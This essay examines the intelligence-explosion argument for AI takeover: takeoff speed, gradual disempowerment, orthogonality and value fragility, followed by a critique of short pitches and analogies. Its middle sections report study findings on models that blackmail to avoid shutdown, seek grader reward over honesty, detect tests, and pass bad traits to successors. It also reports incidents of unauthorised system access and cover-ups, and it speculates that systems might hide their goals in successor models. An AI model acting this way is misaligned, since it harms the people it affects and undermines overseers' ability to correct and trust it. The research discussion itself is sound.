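### A slow takeoff that is still fast

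Yudkowsky said during the debate that his argument did not need a takeoff of one week and that two years would be enough. "Slow takeoff" can therefore be a misleading name for the opposing view. In a 2018 essay, Christiano defined it as world economic output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

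Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That system will already be worth a lot of money, so many companies will compete to build and use similar ones. The first superintelligence would then enter a world where other people were already using many AI systems nearly as capable as it to run their businesses and defences.

This would make a surprise takeover by one system much harder. People could also notice and correct smaller failures, though perhaps for only a few years. But if AI systems did most of the world's work by then, they could still collectively hold most of the power. Christiano's view therefore affects how claim 4 might come true more than whether it could.

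### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seized power and there was no sudden jump in AI ability. It first explains why economies and governments serve people. People influence these institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and less visibly because the institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

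AI could remove that need. Workers have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour, and Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output had stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI systems do the work, most of that income goes to whoever owns them. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Countries funded mainly by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

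People could lose control of the future to AI systems without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its defence systems may fear falling behind a rival. Companies that profit from the change can also use their profits to lobby against rules that would slow it. In the milder outcome, people are rich but no longer influence where society is going. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

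This argument supports the claim that humans would lose control, but it weakens the claim that the AI systems' values would determine the future. Every AI in the scenario might do exactly what its owner asks. Competition between the owners would cause the loss of control, so training each system to be obedient would not prevent it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

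Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't, and that the same pressures affect the economy, culture and the state at once. Their argument holds only if competition disadvantages nearly everyone who resists. Local campaigns against American data centres show that some resistance succeeds, though they have not slowed the worldwide growth in computing capacity much. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but conflict could also push governments to adopt AI faster, particularly for their armies.

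### Power that depends on adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an earlier step in the argument. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to change the world around it. That power, they argue, depends largely on what people allow the system to do. A hospital or an electricity company has to decide to adopt the system, reorganise its work and satisfy regulators, which takes years however capable the system is. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise factory productivity much because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

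On this view, superintelligence would not determine who controls the future, because people would still choose where to use it and how closely to supervise it. A fast intelligence explosion inside a laboratory could leave most of the world's institutions running as before for some time. Claim 4 would be false by default, and would become true only if people made a long series of bad decisions.

But Kulveit and colleagues describe such a series. They agree that AI gains power through adoption, but question whether people under competitive pressure can hold back. The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. Electricity spread slowly, but Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in little over a year. Anthropic is unusually willing to adopt AI, so its experience is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals would. However, an intelligence explosion would start at an organisation like Anthropic.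 The need for adoption also limits a system's power only while the system stays within its authorised role, because a system that broke into other organisations' computers would not need their permission.

### The people who give the orders

If an AI system obeys its owners, the future may depend on what those owners want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from AI takeover. Bostrom distinguished the people who build such a system from those who control it. Physicists and engineers designed the atomic bomb, for example, but the army directed them, the president directed the army, and the president answered to voters.

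AI could weaken that last connection. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the police and army, and that those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. A ruler with obedient AI systems in those jobs would need far fewer willing supporters. A small group could then hold power that no earlier dictatorship could have kept, even if its AI systems were not much more capable than the people they replaced.

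If AI systems obeyed people, the claim that the systems' own values determine the future would be wrong. The better developers become at making AI obedient, the more the outcome depends on who gives the orders. The systems' values would still matter if developers trained them to refuse some orders, such as an order to help a general overthrow an elected government. They would also matter if the systems only appeared to obey, because the people in command would then be in charge only as long as the systems went along with them.

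*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. That would make both a single ruler and a single dominant AI less likely. But Clymer and colleagues warn that actors will find it harder to agree on safety measures as more of them have the most advanced systems, and a leaked system might keep improving itself in the hands of whoever took it.

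## What values those systems would have

If AI systems come to make most of the important decisions, or only appear to obey the people who do, the future will depend on what the systems are trying to achieve. Claim 5 is that their values will not be good by default, so people have to make them good before the systems become too powerful to correct.

In this argument, a system's *values* are stable dispositions that steer its choices in many situations, whether or not it has feelings or is conscious. For example, a system values honesty if it passes up chances to deceive people, both when it writes code and when it negotiates a contract.

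A common objection is that the word "values" misdescribes trained models. On this view, a language model is a tool that continues a text in whatever way fits, so it may play an honest clerk in one conversation and a ruthless spy in the next. Some evidence supports this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional test in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on the character it was playing.

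A model's dispositions can therefore be much less stable than a person's, but it still has some. A system that works alone for days has to choose between methods that nobody specified, and researchers can measure the pattern in its choices. Instability is a bigger problem for the claim that the systems' values will determine the future, because that claim assumes a single set of values. If a system's conduct depends on the wording of a prompt, accidents might determine much of the future instead, and that possibility is also worrying.

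### Why intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that, with some caveats, a mind of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have a great deal of this skill and use it all to count grains of sand, because it could be good at finding means to a goal without recognizing that the goal is silly.

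Some people expect greater intelligence to bring moral insight. If any sufficiently rational mind would discover certain moral truths, and nobody could grasp those truths without being moved to act on them, then many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals would be impossible. The argument needs both conditions to hold. A con artist understands what trust means to the victim but isn't moved by it, and a superintelligence might understand morality in the same way. Even if moral truths did move every superintelligence, they might not favour people, since they could imply that people should be replaced with happier beings. Philosophers have not settled whether either condition holds, so relying on both would be risky.

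Still, the orthogonality thesis supports claim 5 less than people often suppose, because it is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Engineers could build bridges that fall down, but they don't choose designs at random, and AI companies don't choose goals at random either. The thesis is a good answer to someone who thinks that a clever machine must be kind, but it isn't a reason to expect that the machine will be unkind.

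That reason is supposed to come from *instrumental convergence*. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess would try to get more computing power and would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. In Bostrom's version, sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their present goals. These help with almost any final goal, so even a goal that isn't hostile to anyone can be dangerous.

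The reasoning applies best to a system that pursues one goal far into the future and gives little weight to anything else. A system whose only goal is to finish a report today has no reason to acquire a power station. Omohundro also wrote that the drives would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them, which leaves open how hard they are to counteract.

Something like Omohundro's robot has already appeared in tests. In one fictional scenario, an AI with the goal of serving American interests learns that its company will shut it down, and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that a shutdown would end their ability to serve the goal. Kutasov and colleagues instead think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in stories tend to do. The setting was unfamiliar because Claude's safety training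 at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, with hardly any cases in which the model acted through tools. If so, the model was imitating a machine that protects its goals, and better stories might help, though they would help much less if the model really was protecting its goals.

### Fragile values and permanent ones

Yudkowsky's essay *Value Is Fragile* (2009) argued that people care about many different things, and that a future missing just one of them could be nearly worthless. For example, a mind with every human value except a desire for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. On this view, developers could get an AI's values almost right and still bring about a nearly worthless future.

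In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) replies to a later statement of this worry by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that AI systems with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. People hire accountants without checking that the accountants share their whole idea of the good life. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), he calls these situations "dangerous inputs", meaning those in which a system could succeed at going rogue. His plan is to start by making systems follow instructions where disobedience would be harmless, and he aims to extend this to the dangerous cases.

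That is a less demanding goal than the one Yudkowsky describes. The fragility of value matters most if a system arranges the whole future according to its own values. If it reliably follows instructions, people can notice that something is missing and ask for it, although the outcome then depends on who gives the instructions. Carlsmith's reply seems right about what safety requires, but it depends heavily on good behavior in harmless situations carrying over to dangerous ones.

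*Value lock-in* is a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer be changed. Human regimes have never kept their values fixed for long, partly because rulers die and their heirs disagree with them. Software doesn't age, and a system could detect drift in its values by comparing itself with exact copies it had saved. A dominant system would probably try to preserve its present goals, because doing so is useful for almost any goal. If it succeeded, people might never get the chance to correct a mistake in the first such system.

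Locking in an AI system's values is also dangerous when nobody makes an obvious mistake. If the governments of 1700 could have fixed their values permanently, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. Good starting values would therefore have to include a willingness to accept correction, but a system that accepts correction from anyone will also accept it from people who would make its values worse.

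### What passes from one system to the next

In a recursive process, a system with bad values helps to make its successor. Developers already train models on text written by other models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines three "hereditary traits" in a version of Google's Gemini trained on example answers: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. The confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model that wrote the examples.

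Deleting the bad examples often doesn't stop a student model from picking up a bad trait from its teacher. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. They still don't know which features of the remaining data carry it. If a teacher behaves well, that behaviour should pass to the student in the same way.

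How much inheritance matters depends on correction. Suppose that each new generation has a 2% chance of picking up a serious hidden fault. If nobody ever removes a fault, the chance that the twentieth generation has one is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

If each generation instead has a 50% chance of finding and removing an existing fault, the risk never rises above about 4%, however many generations there are. These numbers are illustrative. But in an automated company, the systems that look for faults may have inherited the same faults, so the chance of finding them could fall just when people are relying on it.

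A system with goals of its own, like Good's selfish machine, would have a version of the alignment problem too. If it wants its goals to last, a more capable successor with different goals is a threat to it, much as that successor is to people. If it couldn't solve the problem, it would have a reason to slow the loop down, or even to warn its developers.

This brake could easily fail. The company decides whether to train a successor, so the system may only be able to choose between a successor it helped shape and one it didn't. If it stalls, the company may replace it sooner. Shaping a successor may also be easier for the system than for the developers, since traits can pass from one model to another through its outputs even when nobody intends it. And a system that cares only about its current task has no reason to care what its successor is like. Systems with long-term plans are the most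 likely to be cautious, but they might act on that caution by secretly building their own goals into the next model.

### Training a model to behave well

Much of the optimism about claim 5 rests on how developers now make AI systems. The systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and companies then train them to have a particular character. Anthropic trains Claude with a 20,000-word constitution that describes Claude's values and ethical framework. Amanda Askell, who leads this work, discusses it in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned". evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a median human would want, but remains very worried about future systems.

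Kutasov and colleagues tested how far such training carries over to new situations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different sets of extra training data, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Anthropic had trained the underlying model before publishing these scenarios, so it couldn't have read about them. The table gives the average over the three tests. (A *token* is a word or a piece of one.)

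| Extra training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens in which an AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | about 1% |

Explaining the reasons for correct choices had a large effect on the model, while showing it thousands of such choices had surprisingly little. The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data about similar dilemmas, even though the AI in the advice data never has to act. Much of its effect came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

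The advice data also improved the model's results on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas close to the tests did not, so a company that used those dilemmas could get an excellent score on the tests without making the model much safer. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

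These results come from older, mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

OpenAI has found a similar effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of practice in traits such as honesty and openness to correction to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one trained with the same compute but without this practice. Practice in health conversations alone reduced deception and cheating elsewhere. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others, perhaps because their data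 was not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve.

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, gave a less hopeful assessment in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic has investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which were real rather than part of story-like tests.

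Lindsey and Kutasov disagree less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training carried over badly, and they needed many attempts to find a kind that carried over well. Lindsey describes what often happens across a company's work, while Kutasov and colleagues reported how their best methods did on a handful of measures. Both accounts fit the wording of claim 5 rather well, since good behaviour didn't come by default and deliberate work produced a good deal of it.

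It is hard to tell from a model's good behaviour which values it has learned, because the same correct examples are compatible with more than one set of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour, but first trained each on documents about a different specification of how a model should behave. The models could end up with different values. Developers can use this to steer what a model learns.

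### Learning to please the grader

A desire for high scores is a value that fits almost any training. In reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores the model's attempts. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to do what they intend behaves identically to one that tries to get high scores.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although completing the task meant breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from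 a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage. A tester who looked only at that condition would have concluded that training had improved its values.

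The pattern reappeared in a test about falsifying reports and, though more weakly in some tests, in disagreements over trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks. The later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws, but their preferences among those other authorities changed much less. They had therefore probably not just become better at absorbing documents.

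The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the false documents may have changed more than the beliefs they were meant to change. OpenAI also gives its released models safety training, which these versions lacked. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training could teach a model of this kind what safety graders want without changing its underlying aim, but they didn't test this.

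More varied training may not help by itself. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same compute, greater variety favours strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that more varied safety training helped good behaviour to spread. The two results are compatible if variety favours whatever works across all the tasks. Honesty would then benefit only if the graders could reliably tell it from a good imitation.

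### Getting AI to do the alignment work

If AI systems can do research, they could also work on alignment, and each generation could help make the next one safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a model. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods still worked when applied to models more than four times larger.

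All ten faults had public benchmarks, so the agents always had a score to improve. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that most alignment research lacks such a score. Nobody has a good measure of whether a system would seek power if it could, and some of the properties developers want have no agreed definition. Research on making AI more capable has plenty of scores, so automation might speed it up much more than alignment research. Researchers would then have less time than they do now to solve the hardest parts of alignment.

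People would also struggle to check the work. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers could produce about a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand people working full-time could read roughly a hundred million words in that time. They would have to rely on AI systems to summarise nearly everything, and a trustworthy AI summariser is one of the things alignment research is meant to produce. The plan can still work if early systems are trustworthy enough to help align slightly better ones.

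### Systems several generations on

Experiments on current models can show that a training method works or that a score is misleading, but they can't directly test the case that matters most for claim 5, a system that could take control and get away with it. Researchers can only stage such a situation, and models increasingly detect when a situation is staged. Lermen cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of test awareness in 29% of transcripts but mentioned being tested in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed these internal signs, misbehaviour rose modestly.

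Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide as well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Later systems may also be trained with methods that don't exist yet, and present results are little evidence about those. *Returning to ARC*, an online essay on alignment research, offers a guess of 20–30% for the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Even if those methods hold until then, the guess doesn't cover the systems that would come afterwards.

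The evidence is most informative about the next generation of systems, which is likely to resemble the present one. Developers could test each generation and fix the problems they find before moving on to the next, as long as the fixes keep pace with progress in capability. Anthropic took about six months to get from Claude Opus 4, whose audit revealed the blackmail problem, to Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to which it applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. At ten times the pace, the same progress in capability would take about 18 days.

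## How the argument is worded for newcomers and what gets left out

Most newcomers meet the argument in a minute or two of conversation or in a short news article. Neither is long enough to cover the returns to research or the tests for reward-seeking, so every version leaves something out. The omissions vary a good deal, and a listener who finds one version convincing may not have heard all five claims.

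### Five short versions

A LessWrong user offered one of the most compact versions to someone asking how to interest near-strangers in the dangers of AI. The user argues that people will at some point build artificial systems that are "more generally capable" than humans. These systems will tend to be the main drivers of their own development, in a feedback cycle called the intelligence explosion, and the values of the systems that emerge will then probably determine the future. The user ends by mentioning a worldwide research effort to make those values include humanity's well-being.

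The wording qualifies claim 4 with "likely". It names claims 2 and 3 but gives no argument for them, so the listener has to take it on trust that this kind of feedback cycle explodes. Claim 1 is stronger than it needs to be, because a system could take over AI research without being generally more capable than people. The listener has to infer claim 5 from the fact that researchers are working on the problem.

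Another LessWrong user wrote a 230-word pitch for smart people who are new to the subject. The writer says that an AI that can design a smarter AI starts a chain in which each step is "probably even faster", but admits that the speed and date of this takeoff are very hard to predict. Most of the pitch is about claim 5. The writer argues that people understand little of what goes on inside present systems, that they can select only for systems that seem friendly from outside, and that human values are a tiny part of the space of possible values. The writer is less cautious at the end, saying that humanity "wouldn't have a chance" of stopping a superintelligence with other goals. The point about the space of values restates the orthogonality thesis and has the same weakness, which is that developers don't pick values at random.

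In his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris asks the audience to accept only three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. Harris stresses that the rate of progress doesn't matter, since "any progress is enough". His argument that machines will become superhuman doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, which he presents as a further risk. But he later says that "we only have one chance to get the initial conditions right" with a superintelligent AI that can change itself. This claim does depend on the rate of progress, because people would probably have many chances if machines improved slowly.

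The LessWrong wiki offers a story rather than a pitch. In it, an AI goes from using other people's computers to developing nanotechnology and building a supercomputer out of bedrock. Each step makes the next one possible, which makes claims 2 and 3 easy to picture. The story also presents guesses as events. The AI works out a new kind of manufacturing by calculation, apparently without any failed experiments, and nobody interferes. The story doesn't mention the AI's values.

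News explainers tend to leave out different parts of the argument. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance, and warns that it could make systems harder to control. Scribner also reports critics' view that the milestone is mostly about automated coding, mentions that unwanted traits can pass from one model to the next, and quotes Good's famous sentence, including its condition that the machine be docile. But Scribner doesn't explain why the process would speed up or how far it might go.

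Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) does give a reason for the speed-up, from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre argues that AI works much more quickly than people, so progress gets faster as AI does more of the research. That is a good reason to expect one acceleration when machines take over from people, but not to expect the machines' own pace to keep rising, as claim 2 requires.

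| Version | 1. AI matches people at AI research | 2. Each improvement speeds up the next | 3. It runs far past human level | 4. AI shapes the future | 5. Good values take work beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-cycle pitch | Stated, in a stronger form | Assumed | Assumed | Stated as likely | Implied |
| 230-word pitch | Assumed | Stated as probable | Assumed | Stated as certain | Argued for |
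| Harris | Stated, in a stronger form | Treated as unnecessary | Stated as very likely | Stated as a danger | Stated |
| Nanotechnology story | Assumed | Shown as an event | Shown as an event | Assumed | Absent |
| Scribner | Stated as not yet true | Absent | Absent | Stated as a risk | Stated as a risk |

Of these five, only Harris gives a reason for claim 3. That reason supports the possibility of intelligence above human level, but it doesn't show that self-improvement would produce it.

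### Choosing the words

The feedback-cycle pitch uses "artificial systems" instead of "AI" so that listeners will form a new mental category and not file the idea with the science fiction they know. It uses "capable" instead of "intelligent" because talk of intelligence makes people think of elitism and their own inadequacy. "Capable" also makes people more likely to ask "capable of what?", an advantage the author doesn't mention. Unfortunately, the pitch's next sentence brings back "intelligence" in the phrase "intelligence explosion".

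Avoiding the term "AI" probably made more sense when fewer people had used a chatbot. People who use one every day already think of AI as more than science fiction, and may find "artificial systems" evasive.

*My Elevator Pitch for FAI* (friendly AI) starts with a thought experiment rather than with self-improvement. Its author, who tried it mostly on mathematicians, asks listeners to imagine technology so powerful that someone could remake the world by pressing a button. Computers do what people say, not what they want, so whoever presses the button must know exactly what they want and be able to program it. The author says listeners agree easily because the button is a good thing and so doesn't frighten them. The pitch's first question is one that nearly everyone answers "yes". The author calls such techniques "Dark Arts", a half-joking name for persuasion that doesn't rely on reasons.

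The line about computers doesn't describe present models well, since they usually understand what a request means. One commenter objected at the time that intelligent machines would probably not be so literal-minded. It is still an open question whether a system that understands what people want will also act on it.

Some words confuse newcomers because they are obscure or have several meanings. A reader of the 230-word pitch complained about "lightcone", a physicist's term for everything that events here could ever affect, when "the future" would have done. "Singularity" is more familiar but has too many meanings. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, and quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". For Vinge the word meant a limit on prediction,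 and in mathematics it means growth that becomes infinite. Altman's statement could be true in Axios' sense but never in the mathematical one. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, people have used the term inconsistently and alignment researchers have mostly stopped using it.

Saying that an intelligence explosion "will" happen also leaves out the possibility that people choose to prevent it. Harris allows that people might stop improving their machines, but only after something like a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, and describes them as being on a train with "no brake to pull". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, argues that an explosion becomes far more probable if companies choose to automate AI research, and that people could decide not to. Harris's wording leaves newcomers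 with nothing to do but prepare. The usual short argument has the same effect, since it goes straight from "this will happen" to "so give the systems good values".

An introduction to the argument can include caveats without becoming much longer. Anthropic introduces fully autonomous self-improvement with the words "Taken far enough, and given enough compute" and adds that it is not inevitable. The company also describes a future in which the trend stalls, perhaps because more data and compute don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. It considers this future unlikely, but readers learn that it is possible.

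### The usual comparisons

A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker is an everyday example of feedback. The microphone picks up a faint hiss, the loudspeaker plays it louder, and the microphone picks it up again. The hiss quickly becomes a howl if each trip returns more sound than went in, and dies away if it returns less. The comparison with an intelligence explosion is accurate about this threshold and also about the growth ending, since an amplifier can only get so loud.

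The comparison to audio feedback is misleading because feedback makes a sound louder but no better. Salvaggio uses the comparison against the argument, worrying that a loop of near-identical agents would only amplify noise. But an amplifier has no means of selecting better sounds, while an AI company has at least some tests of whether its systems are improving.

Compound interest is a gentler analogy, which may be why speakers like it. Interest is added to the balance and earns more interest, as better AI might help to make AI better still. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, suggests a useful test for whether a process works like this, which is to add an extra $10,000 to the account and see whether the output goes up. For computer chips, the equivalent would be to give Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, but no knowledge from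 the future, and see how much sooner the next chip arrives. Engineers already use computers to design computers, but that alone doesn't show that faster computers would speed them up much.

However, ordinary compound interest isn't explosive. A 2018 blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a savings account at 1%. It grows exponentially, but takes about 70 years to double and doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. To match Claim 2, the interest rate would have to rise with the balance. If a $1,000 balance earned 5% until it reached $2,000, then 10% until it reached $4,000, and 20% after that, its first three doublings would take about 14, seven and four years.

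Savers also earn interest without any effort, while each improvement in AI is a new discovery. The Princeton post gives a case in which reinvestment achieves very little. If a machine's rate of progress depends only on the logarithm of its intelligence, each tenfold increase in intelligence adds the same amount to that rate. Its intelligence then grows only slightly faster than a straight line.

The nuclear chain reaction has the most dramatic threshold. According to Yudkowsky (2008) in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi calculated that the Chicago pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers. Anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. The comparison is therefore a reply to people who assume that small changes in AI can only have small effects. But Fermi could calculate the threshold from a theory, and nobody has such a theory for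 AI research, where estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1.

Yudkowsky conceded that a self-improving AI couldn't be directly analogous to a pile of uranium. One fission is the same as the next, while a programmer can't repeatedly apply the same improvement to the same line of code. The neutrons in the pile also left the multiplication factor *k* unchanged, while claim 2 requires each round of self-improvement to raise the growth rate. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book on AI risk, comes closer to claim 2 by imagining that the growing number of neutrons had itself pushed *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02, faster than anyone could respond.

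Listeners are also likely to remember the bomb rather than the pile. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this jump came from switching between two natural sources of energy, chemical and nuclear, with nothing in between. That switch has no obvious counterpart in AI. The comparison describes how one pile goes from quiet to active, and gives no reason to expect AI technology as a whole to leap the way explosives did.

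The comparison with other apes is about power. *My Elevator Pitch for FAI* asks listeners to imagine putting humans into a world of chimpanzees, and then AI into a world of humans. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people now decide whether they live or die. Harris uses ants to add that harm doesn't require hatred. People step around ants on the pavement, but destroy them without a thought when they want to put up a building. Both comparisons correctly show that a large gap in ability can decide who is in charge, and that indifference can be enough to do harm.

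But chimpanzees did not build humans. They didn't train the early ones, test them or keep a hand on the power switch, and people can do all of this with AI. Human dominance also took more than individual brains. Hastings-Woodhouse attributes it to humanity's *collective* cognitive power, and a single person dropped into a forest without tools would not rule the chimpanzees there. (AI systems could work together in enormous numbers, so this objection may not help people much.)

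The comparison is weaker still as support for claim 2. In Yudkowsky's account, humans pulled ahead through a cascade in which modelling other minds led to language, language led to politics, and so on. Natural selection did not speed up during this cascade, and early humans did not redesign their own brains. The difference between humans and chimpanzees suggests that modest improvements can add up to a very large gap, but it isn't an example of self-improvement.

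### What goes wrong in the shortening

Listeners can easily take "smarter" to mean higher on a single scale. Harris asks the audience to picture a line with a chicken at one end, then ordinary people, then the mathematician John von Neumann, and a long empty stretch beyond him. This picture implies that AI overtakes people at a single moment. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that machines passed the best humans at different times, at chess in 1997, Go in 2016 and poker in 2017. Those examples are all games, but models' abilities within AI research are just as uneven. Speakers can avoid most of this confusion by naming the task they mean.

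Short versions of the argument often treat "can improve itself" as if it meant "will improve without limit". A commenter on *My Elevator Pitch for FAI* offered a four-sentence version in which an AI of roughly human ability will "want to improve itself", because that helps with its goals, and in the next sentence is far above human level. This leaves out whether the AI would be able to improve itself. The 230-word pitch uses "and so on" in place of an argument that the improvement would continue. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* sets out the chain more slowly: people build an AI slightly better than they are at AI design, it designs one better than itself, and so forth. This wording makes it easier to notice that each improvement could be smaller than the last.

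Harris's remark that any progress is enough has the same fault. If the yearly gains kept halving, machines could improve forever without reaching human level, so the rate matters.

A listener who hears only that an intelligence explosion would be "fast" can't tell how fast the speaker means. Harris estimates that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biological ones, so a machine as clever as a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only thinking. If the team needs a month-long experiment before it can take the next step, faster thinking doesn't shorten the month. A 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, used a definition specific enough to dispute, in which feedback from automated research makes technological progress more than ten times faster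 in under five years. Yudkowsky's 2001 scenario takes only weeks or hours.

Speakers also tend to move quickly from what the systems can do to what they will want. In the feedback-cycle pitch, capable systems appear in one sentence and their values determine the future in another, with no explanation of why the systems would have lasting values of their own or why their owners' wishes would not matter more. The 230-word pitch's writer acknowledged part of this gap in a reply to a reader, saying that a fuller introduction would explain why AI systems able to do very hard new tasks would pursue goals, but that this had proved difficult to get across. That is an understandable reason to leave the step out, though it is one of the steps a sceptic would most want to examine.

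Short versions of the argument also leave out uncertainty. They say each step "will" happen, so the whole argument sounds like one confident prediction, even though the uncertainty grows with each step. If a listener gives each of the five claims a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is only about 17%, far from the certainty that "will" implies. This isn't the chance of losing control to AI, which could also happen without an intelligence explosion.

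### A version that keeps the doubts

The following takes about 120 words, roughly half the length of the longer LessWrong pitch:

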